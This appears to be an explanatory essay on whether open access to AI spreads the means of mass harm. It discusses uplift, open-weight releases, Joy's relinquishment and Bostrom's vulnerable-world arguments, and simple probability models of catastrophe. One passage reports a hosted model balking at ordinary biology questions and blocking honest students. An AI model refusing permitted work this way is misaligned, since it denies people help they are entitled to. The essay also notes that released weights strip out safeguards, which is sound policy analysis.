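# Does Open Access to AI Also Spread the Means of Mass Harm?

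## What does it mean to say that open AI access spreads the means of mass harm?

Open access to AI means letting anyone who wants a capable AI system have one, with few conditions or none. Supporters call this democratization. Critics reply that a tool that makes everyone more capable also helps the few people who want to kill or cause destruction on a large scale. In biology, for example, a student can ask a chatbot why one virus spreads through the air and another does not, and keep asking until the answer makes sense. Someone who hopes to start an epidemic can have the same conversation with the same model, and no one could tell the two people apart from their early questions.

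Technologies with both beneficial and harmful applications are usually called dual-use. They differ a good deal in how their benefits compare with their dangers. A biology tutor benefits very many people. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives a more worrying example, an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having one, while a malicious user could easily use it to find new toxins.

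Mass harm means killing very large numbers of people, or disabling something that very large numbers depend on, such as a power grid, for long enough to do comparable damage. Most AI-assisted crime falls far short of that. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists hacking, harassment, child pornography and terrorism as crimes that freely downloadable AI could assist. Only the worst hacking and terrorism would count as mass harm. Alexander also points out that AI that doubled the effectiveness of an anthrax mailing might raise its casualties from one to two. Evidence that AI helps some attackers therefore doesn't by itself show that it helps anyone cause mass harm.

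### Hosted models, open-weight models and safeguards

An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers set during training that determines what the model produces in response to any input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, as with ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

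A model can go from a hosted service to downloadable weights in days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, which would let other organizations host and modify K3 themselves. Few individuals own the hardware to run a model that large. But *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the best AI by a year or less.

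Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop people misusing a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes several. A developer that runs the model as a service can monitor use, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), ban users, and withdraw the model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up the safeguards in the service, and the refusal training often does not last either.

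Safeguards on hosted models also burden users, most of them honest. Alexander describes how quickly Claude Fable, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic, seized up at biology questions, though he adds that it now handles them slightly more gracefully. Safeguards meant for attackers block students far more often because there are far more students.

Developers can choose a compromise between full hosting and full release, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers, but these compromises can fail. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others it approved case by case. According to Seger and colleagues, the weights leaked a week later and have been public since.

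### Uplift

Whether any of this matters for mass harm depends on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that a tool provides. As a formula:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the tool}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

Suppose that one novice in a hundred would manage some harmful task unaided, and three in a hundred would manage it with a model. The uplift is two percentage points, but the success rate has also tripled, which sounds much worse. Reports of uplift can mislead by giving only one of these numbers. The second term in the formula, the success rate without the tool, matters as much as the first. People without the tool still have search engines, textbooks and older AI models, so a study that takes those away will overstate what the new model adds.

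The cleanest way to measure uplift is to assign people to tools at random. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, piloted this method on a harmless task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a piece of AI training code run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured speed rather than success, and it compared a new model with an older one rather than with no AI. But the same reasoning applies to dangerous tasks. If people do the same task with randomly assigned tools, a difference in results larger than luck would explain comes from the tool.

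### Four meanings of democratization

"Democratization" has caused almost as much confusion as "open". Seger and colleagues found AI companies using the word for four different goals.

Democratization of use means making it easier for many people to use a technology, as happened with 3D printers in the 2010s. Microsoft meant this when it promised to make AI "accessible to all".

Democratization of development means helping more people build and adapt AI. For example, more than a thousand volunteers around the world spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More modestly, "no-code" tools let people without programming experience make models for their own needs.

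Democratization of profits means spreading the money that AI earns. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. (Seger's shorter account of the paper has "benefits" in place of "profits", which takes in rather more.)

Democratization of governance means giving more people influence over how AI is developed, shared and limited. As Seger observes in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, a public that has a say may choose restrictions, so this kind of democratization need not mean wider access.

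The argument about mass harm concerns the spread of AI use and development, since both give more people access to AI's capabilities. A popular chatbot spreads use, while an open-weight release spreads both, because people who have the weights can retrain the model as well as run it. Sharing profits doesn't spread capabilities, and many of AI's other benefits can also be shared without sharing the tool that produced them. Seger and colleagues return to the example of the drug-discovery system, which a few authorized people could run in a controlled setting while the medicines still went to everyone who needs them. This approach works less well for the biology student, for whom using the model is the benefit.

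### The argument, step by step

The computer scientist Bill Joy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known forms. Applied to AI, the argument has the following basic steps.

1. Capable AI raises what an ordinary person can do. This is false if people with a model achieve little more than they could with a search engine and some patience.
2. Some of what it raises is destructive. This is false if the help runs out wherever the task is a destructive one, for instance because the real obstacles are materials and practised hands, which a model cannot supply.
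3. Among very many people, a few want mass harm. This is false if nobody with access has that wish, or if the people who have it never act on it.
4. Defence does not grow enough to cancel this. This is false if AI helps the people who repair software, detect outbreaks and develop vaccines at least as much as it helps attackers, and helps them in time.
5. So universal access raises the risk of catastrophe. Even with the four premises true, this is false if the people who want mass harm would get equally capable AI without universal access.

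The condition attached to step 5 is disputed. In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies endorsed open-weight AI in an open letter. Astral Codex Ten summarizes their position as the claims that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, and that good people can use it to defend themselves. These claims are separate, so refuting one does not refute the other. The first is an objection to the inference to step 5, and would hold even if defence were hopeless. The second contradicts premise 4.

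Premises 1 and 3 are harder to separate. Alexander takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, where the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups and individuals is zero. Most of the people who tried were very bad at it. That is good evidence about attackers who had no AI, but premise 1 claims that AI makes people better at things, so the record is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were incompetent in ways AI can't fix.

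The conclusion is also limited to the claim that universal access raises the risk. It would hold even if the risk rose only from one in a million to two in a million. It does not follow that anyone should restrict access. Restriction has its own dangers, chiefly that it leaves powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Alexander describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". To justify restricting access, one has to know how much universal access raises the risk and how much harm restriction would do.

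### Where things stand in December 2026

The most capable models open to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are both hosted. They top Epoch AI's capability index, but when Epoch tried them and four other models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Progress looks fastest where someone can check the result. In its predeployment evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

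This unevenness bears on premise 2. A hacking attempt works or fails at once, whereas a biology experiment can take weeks and then fail for reasons nobody can see, so we would expect AI to become dangerous at hacking before it becomes dangerous at biology. The record on hacking fits this so far. AISI counts the April 2026 results of two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023.

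Open-weight models gain a capability some months after the best closed models do. This lead time is about how long everyone has to prepare before the developer loses control of the capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's average for the first months of 2026 was four months, close to the Kimi figure.

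A general index isn't quite the right measure for mass harm, and the lag looks longer on hacking alone. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry estimated that lag in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. American government evaluators at CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because when the leading models improve in jumps, a model a few months behind can be much less capable.

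The measured delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the laboratories have not released, and counting them would lengthen the delay. Three months is therefore probably near the bottom of the plausible range, and about half a year is a better guess for hacking.

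Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with the hosted Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population, or somewhat over 900 million people, used AI in the first quarter of the year. These estimates are rough. Microsoft puts the American share at 31.3%, while Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which surveys people directly, put it at 60.8% in August. Use also varies widely by country, from 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates to far lower rates elsewhere, so universal access is still some way off even for hosted models. The number of people who run open-weight models is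 harder to estimate, because someone who runs one on a private machine does not appear in any company's user count.

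## Where did the argument come from, and how does it run?

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's software had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he had helped create the programming language Java, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. His essay compared the worst weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies that he expected to shape the twenty-first: genetics, robotics, and nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule.

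### Joy's warning

A nuclear weapon requires raw materials that hardly anyone can get, and governments closely guarded the information on how to build one. Chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. He called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction and feared it would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

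Joy worried even more about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply after its release. More people can attempt an attack if knowledge is all they need, and a weapon that copies itself lets each attempt do far more damage than one person could otherwise manage.

Joy was thinking of attackers like Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He also remembered *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, makes a contagious disease and releases it. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

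The essay's predictions have had mixed success. Joy thought that a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but none had happened by 2020. Genetic engineering did become cheaper and easier, so his fear of an engineered plague has held up better than his fear of runaway nanomachines. But he offered little evidence that knowledge alone would be enough, and his main example of a lone biologist causing a plague came from a novel.

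### Why Joy wanted to give up some knowledge

Joy considered and rejected the idea of defending against each technology with some kind of shield. He started with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard some of the planning, thought local defences might stop all but a few percent of the missiles, but called a shield over the whole country nonsense. The few percent that got through would still be enough to destroy many cities, and if a technology can replicate, a single copy getting through might be enough to cause mass harm.

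The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a different shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He concluded that nobody could build adequate shields in time, and that building them would create dangers at least as bad as the original ones.

This is the least supported part of the essay. Joy generalized from a missile shield and an imaginary machine, and he said almost nothing about vaccines or outbreak detection, which don't obviously share their faults. But it explains why he proposed something so drastic. If defence fails, and anyone with the knowledge can do the damage, then only the knowledge is left to control. Joy called his proposal relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

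Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made on its own and without preconditions. He attributed the decision to a calculation that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so inventing them would arm America's enemies. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

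Relinquishment works only if people can check that others have relinquished too. Joy argued that checking gets harder the more the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear weapons were comparatively easy to check, because civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and anyone with the right instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Genetics has no such dividing line, since the same laboratory and skills can produce a medicine or a disease. Companies were also developing the new technologies for sale, so governments could not simply confine the work to secret national laboratories.

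Joy therefore thought relinquishment would need inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, presumably in return for new protections for intellectual property. Scientists would have to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they would suffer greatly for it. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

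The biological weapons treaty was a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. In 2000 it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The treaty also required governments to give up a weapon, whereas Joy was asking companies and universities to give up research that might cure diseases and make a great deal of money.

### What Joy left out

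John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of tunnel vision. They wrote that he could see a technology hurtling towards society but couldn't see any controls, because he was looking only at the technology.

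Their main example was nuclear power. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, recalled a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that every house would soon get its heat and light from its own supply of uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours, treaties and technical trouble had all limited the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had recently run into similar problems. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other crops.

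Brown and Duguid write that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They see somebody take the first step and assume that the rest will be easy. Many steps lie between genetic engineering and a plague that wipes out humanity, and people can intervene at many points.

Brown and Duguid also disputed the idea that replication continues by itself, since anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them, and human hosts can organize against it, as they have with sanitation and disease tracking. They cited the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who pointed out that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled conditions and were nowhere near robust enough to survive outside them.

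These are good objections to a story in which technology destroys humanity by accident, but they work less well against a malicious individual. Monsanto, one of the companies developing modified crops, needed customers, fields and permits, so boycotts and regulators could slow it down. Someone secretly making a weapon doesn't need customers or permits. Brown and Duguid did observe that laboratories watch one another closely, which helps when the attacker works in one. They also granted that people might use these technologies to do savage things, but denied that the damage would extend to society as a whole. Yet a disease that burnt itself out after killing a tenth of humanity would fit their account of viruses and still be the worst catastrophe in history.

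Part of the reply has aged badly. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning and language abilities of a five-year-old. Other parts, especially their warning about exaggerated threats, have aged better. Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun food helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggeration in their own time would make civil liberties look like an expendable luxury.

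They didn't want Joy to keep quiet, though. They thought Malthus's warning had helped prevent the future it described, because people who heard it could act, and they hoped Joy's warning would do the same.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and most of the balls drawn so far have been white. Grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

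Bostrom imagined a small change to the history of nuclear physics to show what a black ball might look like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what Szilard should do if anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

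He can keep quiet, but other physicists will have the same idea. He can ask them to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, the expelled students will try to guess the reason, and some will guess correctly. Scientists in other countries will make the discovery anyway.

Once the secret is out, the government can't get rid of metal, but it could try to remove the other materials by banning glass production and seizing batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen would destroy many cities before these measures took effect. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity, and submit to police raids and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic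 version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Although the story isn't evidence that any such technology exists, it shows that our safety from homemade nuclear weapons depends on uranium being hard to enrich. That difficulty comes from physics, not from any law or institution, and nobody knew about it in advance.

### What makes a world vulnerable?

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

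1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can punish most crimes, but they can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing them, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when they believe their vital security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

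Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by at most about 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

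He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify drastic changes to policing and government. He thought even people who hate surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The hypothesis is still much more demanding than many discussions of misuse suggest. An attack that killed a million people would be an appalling act of mass harm, but it would fall far short of his threshold.

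Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. A vulnerable world could still avoid disaster if it left the default condition, or if somebody invented a protective technology that closed the vulnerability.

### Easy bombs and easier plagues

The danger that matters most for open access to AI is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. He also describes three other types. A Type-2a technology gives powerful states strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for example by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. A Type-2b technology gives millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster, as in a much worse version of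 global warming. A Type-0 technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident.

Bostrom uses two examples to show when mass destruction becomes too easy. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions after one release. One successful group would be enough to destroy civilization, and Bostrom would expect that to happen within a few years.

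The difficulty is the same in both examples, and only the harm per success differs. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is moderately easy. The original glass-and-battery bomb is an example of the extremely easy case. Hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city, although no single person could carry bombs to all of them.

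Because of this trade-off, an AI model that made some ordinary crime effortless might raise the chance of devastation less than one that made starting a plague difficult rather than nearly impossible. Self-replication, which Joy treated as the main danger, is in Bostrom's scheme one way that a single successful misuse of a technology can do enormous harm.

Bostrom uses the vocabulary of the open-access debate when he writes that research in fields such as synthetic biology might produce a discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction". He means democratization of use, not of governance, which would hardly help an attacker because almost everyone would vote against him.

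### Why Bostrom ends up with surveillance

Bostrom considers several ways out of a Type-1 vulnerability, and finds most of them useful but incomplete.

He thinks it's unrealistic to stop technological progress altogether, because that would mean stopping invention almost everywhere. He also thinks success would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently. But he agrees with Joy that people should leave some research alone. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could let a smaller and less conspicuous plant produce bomb material. He would also speed up protective work such as monitoring for outbreaks. He calls this approach differential technological development. It gives people more time, but it can't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

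Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a black ball would require one willing person or thousands. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing people makes a difference only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

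Some illustrative numbers make this clearer. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be roughly 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that a campaign of some kind reduced them to 4,000, and that the number required is at least one. Then the proportional fall in risk is

$$\frac{\log 8000-\log 4000}{\log 8000}\approx 0.08$$

Removing half the would-be destroyers therefore leaves 92% of the risk. This result depends heavily on the assumption about powers of ten. If we knew that devastation required 5,000 attackers, the same campaign would prevent it entirely.

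Screening people is more promising in the early years of a technology, when only specialists with the right equipment can use it. Employers could vet the staff of the relevant laboratories while everyone else prepared. Bostrom supposes that several years might pass before an average person could master the technology. A capable AI tutor might shorten that period considerably.

The remaining options each fall short. Censorship may not keep the information secret, and even if it does, somebody else can rediscover it. Restricting materials works well against some threats, but it cannot work when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Deterrence works only on attackers who mind getting caught. Caution and risk assessment reduce the danger only if they lead to other action.

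Bostrom is left with preventive policing, which would stop attackers while they prepare rather than punish them afterwards. To show how far it might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software examines the recordings, and when it flags something suspicious, a human officer looks at the video and can send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

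Bostrom would want a state to have such a capability before it needed one, perhaps on standby, because it might get only days or hours of warning. Some Type-1 cases would also require global governance. If a single attacker anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody, so global governance would have to be strong enough to overrule it. Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could entrench a tyranny, and he does not say whether they would be worth having.

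Bostrom says only that intensive policing may be necessary for a *general* ability to survive Type-1 vulnerabilities, including the worst ones. In the hard case he describes, the knowledge has spread, the ingredients are everywhere and no defence exists, so people are the only thing left to control. A real technology may leave more options. For biology, he suggests narrower measures, such as licensing amateur experimenters, requiring background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. The choice between DNA companies and DNA machines is much like the choice between hosting an AI model and releasing its weights.

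### A genius in everyone's pocket

Joy feared that intelligent robots would replace humanity, while AI appears in Bostrom's paper mostly as a tool for watching people. Neither was thinking of a chatbot that would coach an attacker. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that connection in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He headed his section on destructive misuse "A surprising and terrible empowerment" and quoted Joy's essay at length. He had read the essay when it came out 25 years earlier, and it affected him deeply. He now considers it prescient but too pessimistic, and he rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

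Amodei's version starts from the observation that mass killing requires both ability and motive. He suspects that the same person rarely has both. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting, but usually lacks the training and patience to make and release a plague.

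"A genius in everyone's pocket" could break this pattern by giving the loner the abilities of the virologist. Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that helps over weeks or months, as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. The attacker would describe what went wrong, and the model would suggest what to try next. Joy assumed that knowledge would be enough. Amodei fills this gap in the argument by asking how an ordinary person would acquire the practical know-how that published knowledge leaves out.

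The evidence that people able to cause mass harm are less likely to want to is fairly weak. Amodei's own examples had both the ability and the motive: Kaczynski; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995. He also concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated. His explanation is that only able people succeed at difficult attacks, whatever the other would-be attackers are like. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the record of successful attacks to test whether he is right.

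His conclusion doesn't really need the correlation, however. Suppose that among a million people a thousand have the skill to cause a catastrophe and a hundred have the wish. If skill and malice were completely unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.1$$

If everybody had the skill, the number would rise a thousandfold, to 100. A negative correlation would make the starting number smaller than 0.1 and the increase even larger. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can supply the skill and whether people who say they want mass death would go through with it.

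Amodei's remedies are milder than Joy's or Bostrom's. He wants companies to train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and to run classifiers that block such help. The classifiers add close to 5% to the cost of answering users for some of Anthropic's models, which gives a less scrupulous competitor a reason to drop them. He wants governments to first require companies to disclose what they do about such risks, then pass narrower laws as the evidence improves. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so he has a commercial interest in such safeguards. The safeguards also suit the situation he describes, in which people rent access to genius-level models instead of downloading them.

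The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want to release a plague, even if AI could help them do it. A plague might infect the person who released it, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many killers. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work. Fashion also seems to influence how people kill. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain it. Amodei would bet that a biological attack won't happen as soon as the means become widely available. But fashions in killing can change again, and ideologically motivated groups such as the September 11 hijackers have been very patient. He thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

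## How likely is catastrophe when many people hold the means?

Amodei adds up a small risk over millions of people and a few years. The sum needs three numbers: how many people have the means of mass harm (N), what share of them attempt it in a given year (p), and the chance that an attempt succeeds (s). The expected number of successes in a year is

$$\lambda = Nps$$

If attempts are independent, so that one attacker's success or failure has no bearing on another's, the chance of at least one success is

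$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda}$$

The second formula comes from the chance that no catastrophe happens. Each person has a chance of $1-ps$ of not causing a catastrophe during the year. The chance that none of the N people causes one is $(1-ps)^N$, which is very close to $e^{-Nps}$ when $ps$ is small.

### Putting numbers into the model

Suppose that a billion people have access, somewhat fewer than use OpenAI's products each week, and that one in a million of them attempts mass harm each year. That would mean a thousand attempts a year. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. Bostrom uses the same figure for the share of people in the apocalyptic residual, not all of whom would act in any one year.

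| People with access | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 18% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 experts | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 4.9% |

Suppose a thousand unskilled attackers each try once a year, and each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. In about nine years out of ten, they all fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds over a decade is 63%.

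While the risk is low, it rises almost in proportion to s, so even modest uplift matters. Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. Tripling s from one in 10,000 would raise the yearly risk from 9.5% to 26%. Once the risk is very high, small changes in s have little effect on it. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, even halving that rate leaves a 99.3% chance of catastrophe each year.

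Restricting access to 100,000 experts cuts attempts to one every ten years. But an expert who tries has a good chance of succeeding, one in two in this example, so the risk falls only to about half of what a billion incompetent people would pose. Some insider risk remains even if the restriction keeps everyone else out.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, tried to estimate how many such experts there might be. He counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found at most about 180,000. He then supposed that a technique existed with which any of them could end civilization, and that it never failed. In that case the median time until somebody used it is

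$$\text{median survival in years}\approx\frac{0.7}{Np}$$

If one expert in a million used the means to end civilization each year, civilization would have even odds of lasting about four years. At one in 100 million, it would have even odds of lasting nearly four centuries. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe how often people would use a capability that doesn't exist.

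The risk depends on the average chance that a person will act, so treating everybody as equally dangerous is less of a problem than it looks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the model to people with different chances of acting, and shows that one person who is a thousand times more likely to act counts as a thousand ordinary people. But training can change the average. As Sotos points out, somebody who learns the skill in order to use it has a p of 1, and a single such person among the 100,000 experts would raise the yearly risk in the table from 4.9% to over 50%.

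### How often do people try?

A thousand attempts a year is far more than the world has seen. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, analysed 565 events from 1990 to 2020 in which ideologically motivated people outside government used such weapons, planned to, or threatened to. Of these, 123 involved biological agents, about four a year worldwide. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, settled on a rate of about one biological incident a year.

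Perhaps p is hundreds of times smaller than one in a million. Or perhaps many more people would try if they expected to succeed. In that case p depends on s, and a tool that makes attacks easier raises both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. If doubling the success rate also doubled the number of attempts, the yearly risk would go from 9.5% to 33%. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander writes that AI would probably make biological attacks more frequent as well as deadlier.

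Tin and colleagues' figures also support Alexander's claim, based on Wikipedia's list, that the median number of deaths in non-state bioterrorism is zero. The 123 biological events in their database killed 19 people in all, so even if each death came from a different event, 104 events killed nobody. The zero median is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the database includes threats and abandoned plots that never had a chance to kill anyone. The most common agent was ricin, a poison that can't spread from person to person.

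The 565 events killed 980 people in total, so none came close to mass harm. If the yearly risk of catastrophe had been 9.5% throughout those 31 years, the world would have had only a 4.5% chance of avoiding one. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance would have been 73%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence that the yearly risk was well below 10%, but it isn't enough to distinguish a 1% risk from one of practically zero. It is even weaker evidence about the risk in a future where attackers have better tools.

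Two forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction have not held up well. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a "mass casualty event" with such weapons within five or ten years. An American commission later judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use one somewhere by the end of 2013.

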